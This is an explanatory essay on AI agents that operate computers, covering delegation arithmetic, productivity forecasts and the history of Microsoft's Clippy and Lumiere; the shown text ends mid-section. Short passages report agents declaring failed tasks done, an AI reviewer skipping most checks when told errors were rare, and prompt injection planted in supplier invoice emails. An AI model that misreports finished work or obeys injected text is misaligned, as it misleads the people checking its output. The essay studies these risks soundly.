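# AI agents that operate a computer: their effect on productivity, and the record of Clippy and other promoted assistants

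## What computer-using agents do and when delegating to them saves time

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, often with code as well. A person states what they want, and the agent opens the programs, finds the right buttons and fields, and does the work. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, both offered such agents in 2026. Whether they could transform productivity, meaning output per hour worked, is an open question. Software makers have promoted helpers for office work since the 1990s, and the best known is Microsoft's Clippy.

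The reason to expect more from computer-using agents than from earlier assistants is that they can work across many programs. Most automation works within one application or between two that somebody has connected, but office workers constantly move information between programs, such as copying a figure from an email into a spreadsheet and then into an accounting program that may be fifteen years old. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts brittle integrations for single applications with agents that can work in any graphical interface (the windows, menus, buttons and fields through which people operate software), including a company's own internal tools. Nobody will ever build a special connection for many of those tools, but an agent that can use whatever a person can use doesn't need one, and improving the agent improves its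 work in every program. The time it saves still depends on its speed and accuracy, which the ability to work in many programs doesn't ensure.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a clerk must copy the invoice number, date and amount from each of a dozen supplier emails into an accounting program. The clerk gives the agent that goal in a sentence or two. The agent then works in a cycle that Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* calls an "agent loop". The model operates the computer only through a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. The model requests a screenshot, and the harness takes and returns it. The model then chooses one of 17 actions, such as left-clicking at a given pixel position, scrolling, typing text, or zooming in on a region too small to read. The harness carries out the action, the model gets a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

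In the invoice example, the model clicks to open an email and zooms in to make the total legible. It then clicks to bring the accounting window forward, clicks the amount field, and types the figure. The next screenshot shows whether the figure is in the right field. After the last invoice, the model replies with text instead of another action, and the loop ends. The loop also ends if it reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds, even if the task is unfinished. To save time, the model can send a short batch of actions, such as click, type, screenshot. If one action in the batch fails, the harness should skip the rest, because text typed after a missed click goes into whatever field is active.

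Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to inspect a screenshot after every step. Wei and colleagues distinguish between stalls, in which the agent repeats useless actions, and "silent semantic drift", in which it makes one mistake and then continues with steps that make sense from there. For example, an agent might open last month's invoice and copy it accurately. In their tests of small models, one model's failed runs averaged 2.8 times as many steps as its successful ones, and a sizeable share of failures still ended with the model declaring the task done. Because drift is harder to spot than a stall, an agent's own report of success is not a substitute for checking its work.

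Invoices carry a further risk because outsiders write them. A supplier's email is a likely place for prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or file that an agent mistakes for its user's instructions. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for ordinary users, strongly advises against letting the agent manage financial accounts. Paying invoices would go against that advice, and copying their figures into a ledger comes close to doing so.

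### Screenshots, accessibility trees, APIs and code

A screenshot is one of several ways for an agent to find out what a program is doing. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, lists four interfaces: the screen, the accessibility tree, the command line (typed commands that work on files and software directly) and the API (which lets one program instruct another without using the screen). The screen is the one that always works, since "every application has pixels".

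The accessibility tree is the structured list of on-screen controls that software exposes to screen readers for blind users. A white box in a screenshot might appear in the tree as an empty text field named "Amount". An agent can fill that field without estimating its position or moving the user's pointer. But the quality of the tree depends on the application. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, notes that custom-drawn content may have no entries, and that items in a long list may be missing until the program draws them. Confirmation that the software received a command also does not establish that the intended change happened.

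According to Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, Claude first tries connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Slack or Google Calendar, and uses the mouse and keyboard when no connector exists. Anthropic says that fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while going through the screen takes much longer and produces more errors.

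OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to operate the interface instead of sending mouse actions one at a time. This changes the loop more than batching clicks does, because the model has to choose every click in a batch before it sees the result of the first, while a program can use loops and conditions to respond to results as it runs. For the invoices, a program could extract the figures from all twelve attachments, fill in three fields for each, check after each entry that the status reads "Saved", and stop at the first mismatch.

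Zhou and colleagues measured the difference on 82 long desktop tasks with eight models. Moving from batched clicking to their full design cut model calls per task by an average of 53% and raised the average share of scored requirements met per task from 45.3% to 64.9%. Not all of this gain came from code, because the full design also gave the models shell commands and let them decide when to look at the screen. Writing clicks and shell commands as programs added 6.1 percentage points over a version that already had both.

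Models have to learn to choose well among these routes. *OS-Helix* (2026), a project to train a single model on both clicking and coding, found that giving a clicking agent access to code did not produce reliable choices. In early training runs, the share of code actions rose steadily while performance fell, because long stretches of code dominated the training signal. Models also differ widely in which routes they use. When Wang and colleagues gave four models the same tools, GPT-5.4 sent 80% of its desktop calls through the accessibility tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent 94% through the screen.

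An agent can use any software through its graphical interface, but doing so is slow, which qualifies the argument for agents based on their reach. Agents do best where someone has already built a faster interface to the software.

### Assistants, scripts and agents

An assistant gives advice. If a clerk asks about invoices, it might explain the accounting program or read out a total, but the clerk still does the typing. A script repeats steps that somebody wrote in advance, such as copying the contents of a particular cell, clicking a button and pressing Enter. Robotic process automation software works this way, repeating scripted clicks and keystrokes in office programs. An agent is given a goal and chooses the steps itself, so it may still be able to handle an invoice whose total is on the second page.

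*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, distinguishes agents from assistants by their authority. It includes only cases in which the user transferred the execution of a task to the system, which excludes plain question-and-answer tools. The distinction between scripts and agents is less clear. For example, OpenAI offers a mode in which the application lists every permitted action beforehand, such as sending a message to billing, technical support, or a human reviewer, and the model only picks one.

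An agent chooses its own steps and may do the same task differently each time, so someone has to check what it did. A script repeats the same steps, so whoever tested it can mostly leave it alone as long as the forms it fills in stay the same.

### Productivity for a task, a firm and a country

For a single task, productivity is finished work per hour of a person's time. For a firm, it is the value the firm adds divided by the total hours its staff work, and for a country it is gross domestic product per hour worked. A gain at one level can be much smaller at the next. A clerk who saves 18 minutes on a half-hour job four times a week saves 72 minutes, or 3% of a 40-hour week. The firm gains only if the clerk uses that time for something useful or the firm pays for fewer hours.

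A real time saving on one task can take a long time to show up in national statistics. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, points out that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first.

### The arithmetic of delegation

Say a task takes a person h minutes by hand. Delegating it costs s minutes to give instructions and v minutes to check the result. With probability p the agent succeeds, and the person is done. Otherwise the person spends c minutes cleaning up and then does the task after all, at the full h minutes. The expected time with the agent is therefore s + v + (1 − p) × (c + h). Subtracting that from h leaves:

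**expected saving = p × h − s − v − (1 − p) × c**

Suppose the invoices take 30 minutes by hand (h), while delegating them takes 3 minutes to instruct the agent (s), 5 to check its work (v) and 10 to clean up if it fails (c). An agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of 15 − 3 − 5 − 5 = 2 minutes, which is hardly worth the effort. At a 90% success rate, it saves 27 − 3 − 5 − 1 = 18 minutes. Delegation breaks even when the success rate p equals (s + v + c) / (h + c), here 18/40, or 0.45.

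The break-even success rate depends heavily on how long the task takes by hand. If the same job took only 10 minutes by hand and the other times stayed the same, the agent would have to succeed 90% of the time to break even. Short tasks are therefore poor candidates for delegation unless instructing the agent and checking its work also take less time. If a clerk reuses one set of instructions for twenty batches, however, the instructions take only 9 seconds per batch, and the break-even rate for the half-hour job drops to about 38%.

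Checking is often the largest term. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's analysis of claims about saved time, re-examines the GDPval figures for GPT-5, a 2025 model. An expert needed 404 minutes per task unaided and 109 to review a draft. The model took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. With the wait included and no clean-up, the formula gives a saving of about 44 minutes per task, a speed-up of 1.12 times. Even a perfect, instantaneous model could not have exceeded 3.7 times, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

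The formula assumes that checking catches every failure, that a failure means redoing the whole task, and that the user loses no time waiting. The second assumption is pessimistic, since a clerk who finds one wrong amount among twelve corrects only that one. The third is plausible if the agent works in background windows while its user does something else, as Anthropic says Claude does on recent Macs, but it is false when the user's next task depends on the agent's result.

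This estimate also leaves out the cost of running the agent. On a benchmark of long computer tasks, Wang and colleagues paid about $10 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $23 with Claude Opus 5. A run of twelve invoices should cost far less. If it did cost $10, saving 18 minutes would be worth the money only for someone whose time is worth more than $33 an hour.

### Errors that nobody catches

Of these assumptions, perfect checking matters most if it is false. Suppose the clerk's check misses three failures in ten, and each missed error later takes up d minutes of somebody's time. The table shows the effect on the half-hour invoice job.

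| Success rate | Saving if checks catch everything | Saving on the clock if checks miss 3 failures in 10 | The same, if a missed error costs 1 hour | The same, if a missed error costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 min | 8 min | −1 min | −82 min |
| 70% | 10 min | 13.6 min | 8.2 min | −40.4 min |
| 90% | 18 min | 19.2 min | 17.4 min | 1.2 min |

Worse checking makes delegation appear to save more time. A clerk who misses an error spends no time cleaning it up or redoing the work, so a study that stopped timing at that point would report a larger saving. The error takes up time later, when a supplier complains or an accountant spends an afternoon on a balance that will not reconcile.

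Lijo proposes reporting how long an error must take to fix before the tool stops saving time. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Extra errors are those beyond what a person would make, since people also copy figures wrongly. The table assumes the clerk makes no such errors, which makes the clerk look better.

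Sometimes it makes sense not to check the agent's work at all. At a 90% success rate, skipping the check saves 27 minutes minus a tenth of d, the time lost to an error. That saves more time than a perfect check if d is under 90 minutes. But nobody knows the success rate in advance. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of results on a given kind of task are wrong requires auditing about 300 of them and finding no errors.

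People who overrate the agent will check too little. Lijo tested a version of this by having an AI model review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The model let no errors through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it didn't check 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the 40. The test used one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people, though the mechanism doesn't depend on the reviewer being a machine.

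*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is and still delegates in ways that hurt the employer. In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker who hands over the task and checks nothing comes out ahead whenever doing it by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort, on a scale that runs to 5. The employer loses from this unchecked delegation at every point on that scale, because it has more at stake in a right answer and bears less of the effort. Workers who are good at catching errors can become more valuable with the AI than they were without it, while those who are worse at it delegate more than their employer would want.

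## Forecasts of software that would operate the computer, from the 1990s to 2026

Predictions that software would take over people's work at the computer go back to the 1980s. By December 2026 many of their deadlines had passed, but some forecasters never said what would count as success.

### Agents in the 1990s

In 1987 Apple released *Knowledge Navigator*, a short film in which a professor talks to a bow-tied assistant on the screen of a folding tablet. The assistant goes through his messages, finds research papers for a lecture and places a call to a colleague. Details in the film suggest it is set around 2011, the year Apple added the voice assistant Siri to the iPhone. Tablets and video calls had arrived by then, but Siri could not help anyone prepare a lecture, so the film's main prediction failed, if a concept film counts as a forecast at all.

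General Magic, a company that Apple spun off in 1990, tried to build something similar for networks. Programmers could use its Telescript language to write an "agent", a small program that moved to other companies' computers and carried out tasks there. Amy Cortese predicted in *BusinessWeek* in 1995 that such an agent could find the best 30-year mortgage and order an application form. In a 1994 article, David Bennahum worried that an agent looked "disconcertingly like a computer virus", because it might do things on people's computers that they did not want. Both articles are in Elon University's archive of early writing about the internet. AT&T built the first Telescript service, PersonaLink, and closed it in 1996. Telescript agents could move only to computers that ran Telescript, and businesses were putting their services on the web instead. The forecast failed, and General Magic shut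 down in 2002.

The British market research firm Ovum expected agent software in the US and Europe to be worth at least $3.9 billion by 2000, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995, according to *Who are Investigating Software Agents for What and Why?*, a mid-1990s survey from BT Laboratories. That is growth of about 52% a year. *Applying Agent Technology*, by Jennings and Wooldridge, cites an unnamed British market researcher's steeper forecast that the worldwide market would double every year, from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2000.

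The two starting figures are a year apart and differ by a factor of 13, even though the smaller one covers the whole world, so the analysts were presumably counting different things. Jennings and Wooldridge applied the word "agent" to everything from the TipWizard in Microsoft Excel to expert systems with thousands of lines of code. Nobody can properly check the dollar figure, but the expectation behind it proved wrong. Nwana and Ndumu, also from BT Laboratories, wrote in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999) that Ovum had "wildly speculated", and they found hardly any systems of cooperating agents in use.

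Nwana and Ndumu explained why with the example of a software travel agent that has to book a trip from a town near London to the American East Coast. It must find the airlines' systems, exchange messages with them in a common format, and share their definitions of terms such as the "first leg" of a journey. Many of the databases it needs are old programs not designed to work with outside software. Nwana and Ndumu knew of three remedies: rewriting the old program, putting a translator in front of it, or adding code to it. Each requires work on every program the agent might need. Computer-using agents add a fourth remedy by using the booking screen that already exists for people. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the failures of the 1990s will recur.

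Nwana and Ndumu were equally sceptical of personal agents. Pattie Maes of MIT had proposed in 1994 that such agents would watch people work, learn their habits and suggest shortcuts. Nwana and Ndumu thought a model of the user was hardly worth building for a simple task, and that an agent couldn't help with a complicated one unless it deeply understood both the user and the task. They mentioned Microsoft's paper clip as an annoyance. Today's language models contain a lot of information about ordinary software before anyone uses them, so the second objection is much weaker, but the first still holds for short tasks.

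Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft at the time, also described agents in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, but his description is too vague to score. Twenty-eight years later, in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, Gates (2023) wrote that agents had "only recently become practical".

### Chat bots in 2016, and Gates's five years

In 2016, Microsoft announced that people would get things done by chatting with bots inside messaging apps. *Hi, My Name Is Clippy* (Ingram, 2016) described bots that would book hotel rooms or sell shirts through programs such as Skype. Facebook had an assistant called M and was about to let outside developers put bots in Messenger, while Slack already let almost anyone build bots for its workplace chat. The companies were thinking of China, where over half a billion people used the messaging app WeChat for everything from dating to banking. But Facebook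 closed M in 2018, and bots came to be used mostly for customer service questions. The companies had set no deadline, but their forecast of how people would use computers also failed.

Gates's 2023 essay set a clearer deadline. *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant* (Taylor, 2023) reported his forecast that within five years, by November 2028, people would tell their device what they wanted and no longer need a different app for each task. The agent would plan a holiday around its user's tastes and book the restaurants, or offer to send flowers to a friend who had just had surgery. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who was then running an AI assistant company, had made a similar five-year forecast in September 2023.

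Gates argued that these agents differ in kind from Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, which he classed as a bot. Clippy worked only in Office and did not learn its users' preferences. An agent would work across applications, remember what its user had done, and make suggestions before anyone asked. The first two are real differences, but Clippy also offered help before anyone asked, and was notorious for it.

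Gates's forecast is still open, although one part came true early, since agents that work across applications are already on sale. His prediction that anyone online would "be able to have" an assistant is easy to fulfill, because a product that everyone can buy and few people use would satisfy it. VentureBeat's *As Bill Gates invests in personal AI* pointed out that he already had a financial stake in the field and had not mentioned it in the essay.

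### Forecasts for 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce' and materially change the ..." that year (quoted in VentureBeat, *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence*, 2025). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of tasks for agents.

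Newport argued a year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that none of this had happened. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He accepted that agents had become very good at programming, but said nothing comparable had appeared for other kinds of work. Altman's forecast seems to have failed for agents that operate ordinary software and to have come much closer for programmers, although he could defend it against almost any outcome because it included the words "may" and "materially".

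In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues expected agents to score 65% in mid-2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark that scores agents on a fixed set of simple desktop tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. OpenAI's Operator scored 38% at the time, and they estimated that a typical skilled person would score 70%.

On 18 July, wingspan (2025) found in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that the best score was still only 45.2%. Lifland replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, but conceded that he had never made this clear. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an agent that the company Simular had built on GPT-5 passed the forecast score on 3 October, though on a revised version of the benchmark and by making ten attempts at each task and selecting the best. Strictly, the forecast failed, but the agent passed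 the score only about five weeks after the end of August.

Other forecasters underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. When they made their forecasts, the best score on the OSWorld benchmark was 24.5%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the result was 72.6%, which Epoch AI had first reported as 66.3%. The optimists tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that time and effort would solve. The pessimists thought language models would struggle with images, but agents could do much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface.

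The survey had no question about how many people would use computer-using agents or how much time they would save. Its closest question was about revenue, which the forecasters predicted much worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This shows that people who follow AI closely sometimes underestimate its commercial success. The revenue figure is weak evidence about computer use, since companies and individuals pay for AI for many other reasons.

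Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that advertisements would present computer-using agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but that the products would "struggle to get widespread usage". They graded their own prediction as correct in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave no usage figures, though Newport's account is consistent with their assessment.

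The AI Futures Project found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The group averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

A few months later, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%. But it also dropped old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the increase may come from that change. The measure closest to productivity, how much AI speeds up software research, lagged well behind the others in both gradings.

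### A decade of agents, and cancelled projects

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, thought talk of a "year of agents" was overprediction and preferred "the decade of agents". In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said he meant an agent one could treat like an employee or an intern. In his view, current agents fell short because they lacked intelligence, could not remember what people told them, and "can't do computer use". He said he based the ten-year estimate on intuition, after about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out.

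Karpathy had already tried to build such software too early, before large language models existed. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned by trial and error, but an agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task and so almost never gets a reward to learn from. He concluded that researchers had to build the language model first.

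Karpathy made his remark about computer use two weeks after Simular's agent had roughly matched a skilled person on OSWorld. He was judging agents by whether he would hire one, which is a much harder test. The programmer Simon Willison, who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, observed that Karpathy was using a different definition of "agent" from his own (Willison, 2025).

Karpathy then changed his mind about coding agents, which he had described as not working. Three months later, The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026) reported that he thought they had crossed a threshold in December 2025. By February, he had written that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His ten-year forecast runs to 2035 and is still open.

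In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also criticized vendors for "agent washing", or relabeling chatbots and older automation as agents. The forecast can't be checked for another year, and even if it proves correct, the result will be hard to interpret. Companies cancel many software projects, and a 40% rate could just as easily mean that the projects were cheap experiments as that the technology doesn't work. In the same announcement Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, so it was not predicting that agents would fail.

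Investors were more hopeful. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI agent companies. In August 2025 they conceded that agents were too slow and expensive to compete with people, but expected "substantial improvements" in capability and efficiency within 6 to 18 months. OSWorld scores rose that autumn, which supports their forecast on capability. Their forecast on efficiency is too vague to score because they did not say how much cheaper or faster agents had to become.

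*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks for each of five subjects, including logistics. The author thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one.

### The economists' arithmetic

None of these forecasts gives a figure for productivity. The economist Daron Acemoglu worked one out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), before computer-using agents were on sale. He estimated the effect of AI on total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, with a short formula:

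**rise in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

For the first term, he started with an estimate that AI could help with about 19.9% of the work in the US economy, weighted by its value. Based on a study of computer vision, he assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of that work within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. For the second term, he averaged the labour savings from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, and got 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total cost is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, spread over ten years. He then lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments used tasks that are easier to learn than much of what people do at work.

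Computer-using agents could raise both terms, because they can use more programs than a chatbot can and do the work themselves. In the invoice example, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time saved 18 minutes out of 30, or 60% of the labour. Using Acemoglu's cost shares, that cuts the total cost of the task by about 32%, before paying for the agent. The table applies his formula to larger values of both terms.

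| Share of all tasks affected | Rise over ten years if costs fall 14.4% | Rise over ten years if costs fall 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.66% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 19.9% (everything AI could help with, on his figures) | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 12.8% |

The share of tasks matters enormously, and it is the number economists know least about. The 23% comes from cameras and image recognition, which need equipment and custom training that an office agent doesn't. But nobody has shown that a 60% saving on copying invoices would hold across a fifth of the economy. The formula also leaves out gains from new products and faster scientific research, which would add to its estimate.

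Later estimates differ mostly because they use different inputs. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and got 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The lowest figure is close to Acemoglu's result, and the median is about ten times as high. OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would make US output 1.5% larger by 2035, which is nearer to Acemoglu's result.

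In November 2025, Anthropic, which sells the technology, estimated from conversations with Claude that the models of the day could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. This was one of the highest figures published. A few months later, Anthropic allowed for tasks that Claude failed, and the figure fell to roughly one point. Counting the time that people spend checking the work would lower it further.

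### Slow adoption and the ready-made remote worker

Acemoglu's formula assumes that within ten years companies will adopt AI wherever it is profitable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this kind of change usually takes longer. They describe four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, some people start using the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise their work around them. AI has sped up the first step a great deal, but the last depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs they had arranged around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that a high benchmark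 score is weak evidence that a product is reliable enough to use.

People who expect faster change reply that agents remove the need to reorganise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". He argued that a company has to change its procedures to get much out of a chatbot, but could take on an agent as it would a new employee, with an account, a laptop and some instructions. Companies might therefore make little use of earlier systems, then suddenly adopt agents once they could work this way. If so, slow adoption so far would be poor evidence of how quickly companies will adopt later systems.

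Aschenbrenner expected this around 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

In the Andreessen Horowitz essay, Zhou and colleagues at the firm make the same case for computer-using agents, which they say "plug in" at the level of the individual worker, without a major overhaul of a company's systems. But they also give reasons to expect a slower process. Companies customise their software so heavily that a general agent is unlikely to be able to use it without training, and often nobody has written down how the work is done. They see this as an opening for startups, which they would like to fund. Training agents and documenting how work is done are the kind of organisational work that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

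An agent that uses existing screens saves a company from rebuilding its software, and the need to rebuild was a large part of what held back the agents of the 1990s. The company still has to decide who checks the agent's work, who is responsible for a wrong payment, and which accounts the agent may open. Companies have long-standing answers to these questions for employees, whom they can train, discipline and sue. The questions would be less pressing if agents were as reliable as good employees, which is why the two sides disagree so much about how soon they will be.

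Programming provides the best evidence that adoption can be fast. The AI Futures Project quotes a report from September 2025 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $500 million in annualised revenue, after usage grew more than tenfold in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would not predict such rapid growth. But programmers can test whether the agent's code works and can usually undo a bad change, while a clerk whose agent has sent a customer the wrong invoice has neither advantage.

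## Clippy, the Office Assistant of 1997

Clippy, officially named Clippit, was an animated paper clip that offered help to people using Microsoft Office. It was the default character of the Office Assistant, which Microsoft introduced in Office 97. It often appeared uninvited, most famously when someone began a letter, and it became the standard example of annoying software. The people who built it have written about what they were trying to do, and they disagree about what went wrong.

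### The office guru

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97 and later ran Microsoft's Office business, describes the assistant's origins in his online memoir, *Hardcore Software*. Windows had made commands easier to reach by putting them in menus, but Microsoft kept adding more of them, and customers wrote in to request features that Office already had. Microsoft responded with tutorials, tips of the day and thick manuals, until users needed an overview of the help. People who got stuck usually went to the office "guru", a colleague who had taken the time to learn the software. Outside Microsoft, McGrenere (2002) noted in *The Design and Evaluation of Multiple Interfaces* that some people called programs with so many features "bloated", and that researchers had paid little attention to the effect on users. Sinofsky's team decided to build the kind of help a guru gave into Office.

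Microsoft had just failed with a friendlier interface, Microsoft Bob, released in March 1995. Bob covered Windows with a cartoon house, where users clicked a pad of paper to write a letter or a checkbook to manage their money while a cartoon dog gave directions. It also offered practical help, such as a sample letter for complaining about lost luggage and the airline's address. But reviewers derided it, and adults found it belittling, according to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post from a society of historians of computing. Bob sold about 58,000 copies before Microsoft dropped it in early 1996. Sinofsky's team concluded that Office users would not accept a whole cartoon world but might accept one character in a small window.

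The new design combined plain-language questions, guesses based on the user's recent actions, and the character itself. The questions were the most mature part, since Microsoft had already shipped them in Office 95 as the Answer Wizard. Most search tools of the time needed an exact word, but with this feature users could ask how to print sideways and get the landscape setting, or how to "hide the elephants" and get the command that hides the paragraph mark, ¶. In *More about learning from the past*, a 2005 post on Microsoft's website, Sinofsky recalled helping a woman at a television taping who wanted to send Christmas cards to all her contacts. The Assistant pointed her to "mail merge", a term she would probably never have searched for, and she was amazed.

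The Assistant tracked the user's recent actions to guess what help they needed. If someone clicked Print, Cancel, and Print again, then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing.

The character came out of research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford, who had found that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to other people. Microsoft hoped that a friendly face would calm users who found computers frustrating. It also made the character deliver Office's ordinary messages, such as the question about saving a file, so even people who never wanted help had to deal with it. Sinofsky calls this the riskiest bet of the three. In a comment on Hardcore Software, a reader familiar with the project points out that Nass and Reeves never recommended such interfaces. They had shown only that a human-like character can provoke a social reaction, and that reaction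 can be annoyance, as it is toward a colleague who keeps interrupting. Bill Gates had doubts from the beginning. He called the character "the clown" and acted out how badly he wanted it to go away.

### How Lumiere guessed what a user wanted

The guesses were based on Lumière, a project that Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research started in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers first tested whether people could make such guesses. They gave spreadsheet tasks to people with different levels of skill in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would be watching. In fact, the help came from an expert in another room, who could see the person's screen and type advice.

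The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard and were often unsure. Bad advice set people back, because they often took it seriously even when it was wrong and started trying out whatever feature it mentioned. The experts then saw them using the feature, took this as confirmation of their guess, and sent more advice about it. With practice, the experts learned to hold back and to write things like "if you are trying to do x, then...".

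Lumiere automated the expert with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. It started with a probability for each goal the user might have and revised it as clues came in. Useful clues included wandering through several menus, undoing a command, closing a dialog box right after opening it, and stopping suddenly. None of these was conclusive, since a user who stopped might be stuck or might have answered the phone.

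A small example shows how the clues combine. Suppose one user in ten wants help with charts, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that these users are four times as likely as others to search through the menus, and twice as likely to pause afterwards. If the two clues are independent, someone who does both has odds of 8 to 9, or a 47% chance, of wanting help with charts. If the person then types a question containing the word "graph", and that word is ten times as likely from someone who wants chart help, the odds become 80 to 9, or about 90%.

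The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and recognised about 600 terms. It gave less weight to older actions, and for some clues experts set the rate of decline as a "half-life". It also kept a lasting record of the tasks each user had mastered, which it could use to adjust its guesses.

Lumiere separately estimated whether the user would welcome help at that moment. If this estimate passed a threshold the user had chosen, a small window appeared with a suggestion and a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology. The same suggestion did not come back until the list of likely problems had changed.

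### What Microsoft left out

Horvitz and colleagues report that most of this was missing from the product. The Office Assistant covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but its models were shallower. It did not keep a lasting profile of its user or estimate the user's skill. It considered only the last few simple actions, and it analysed typed questions separately from actions, so in the chart example it would not have used the searching and the pause to interpret the word "graph". Microsoft also left out the estimate of whether the user wanted to be interrupted, and the Assistant showed its Bayesian guesses only when somebody asked for help.

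Clippy interrupted people anyway, because the Office team had added simple rules that made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, a page about the research, that his group worried when they heard of this plan because they thought it would distract users. They hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to interrupt.

The letter prompt therefore did not use Lumiere's calculations about interrupting. According to Hardcore Software, when a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, Clippy announced that it looked like they were writing a letter. Salon (1997) reported that Horvitz played down how much intelligent work the Assistant could do, and that the Assistant guessed the subject of a question from its keywords.

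### When an interruption is worth it

In 1999 Horvitz published a general rule for deciding when software should act without a request. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, considers four outcomes: the user either has a certain goal or doesn't, and the software either acts or does nothing. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user does have the goal, compared with doing nothing. Let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't have it. If the probability of the goal is p, acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when:

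**p > C / (C + B)**

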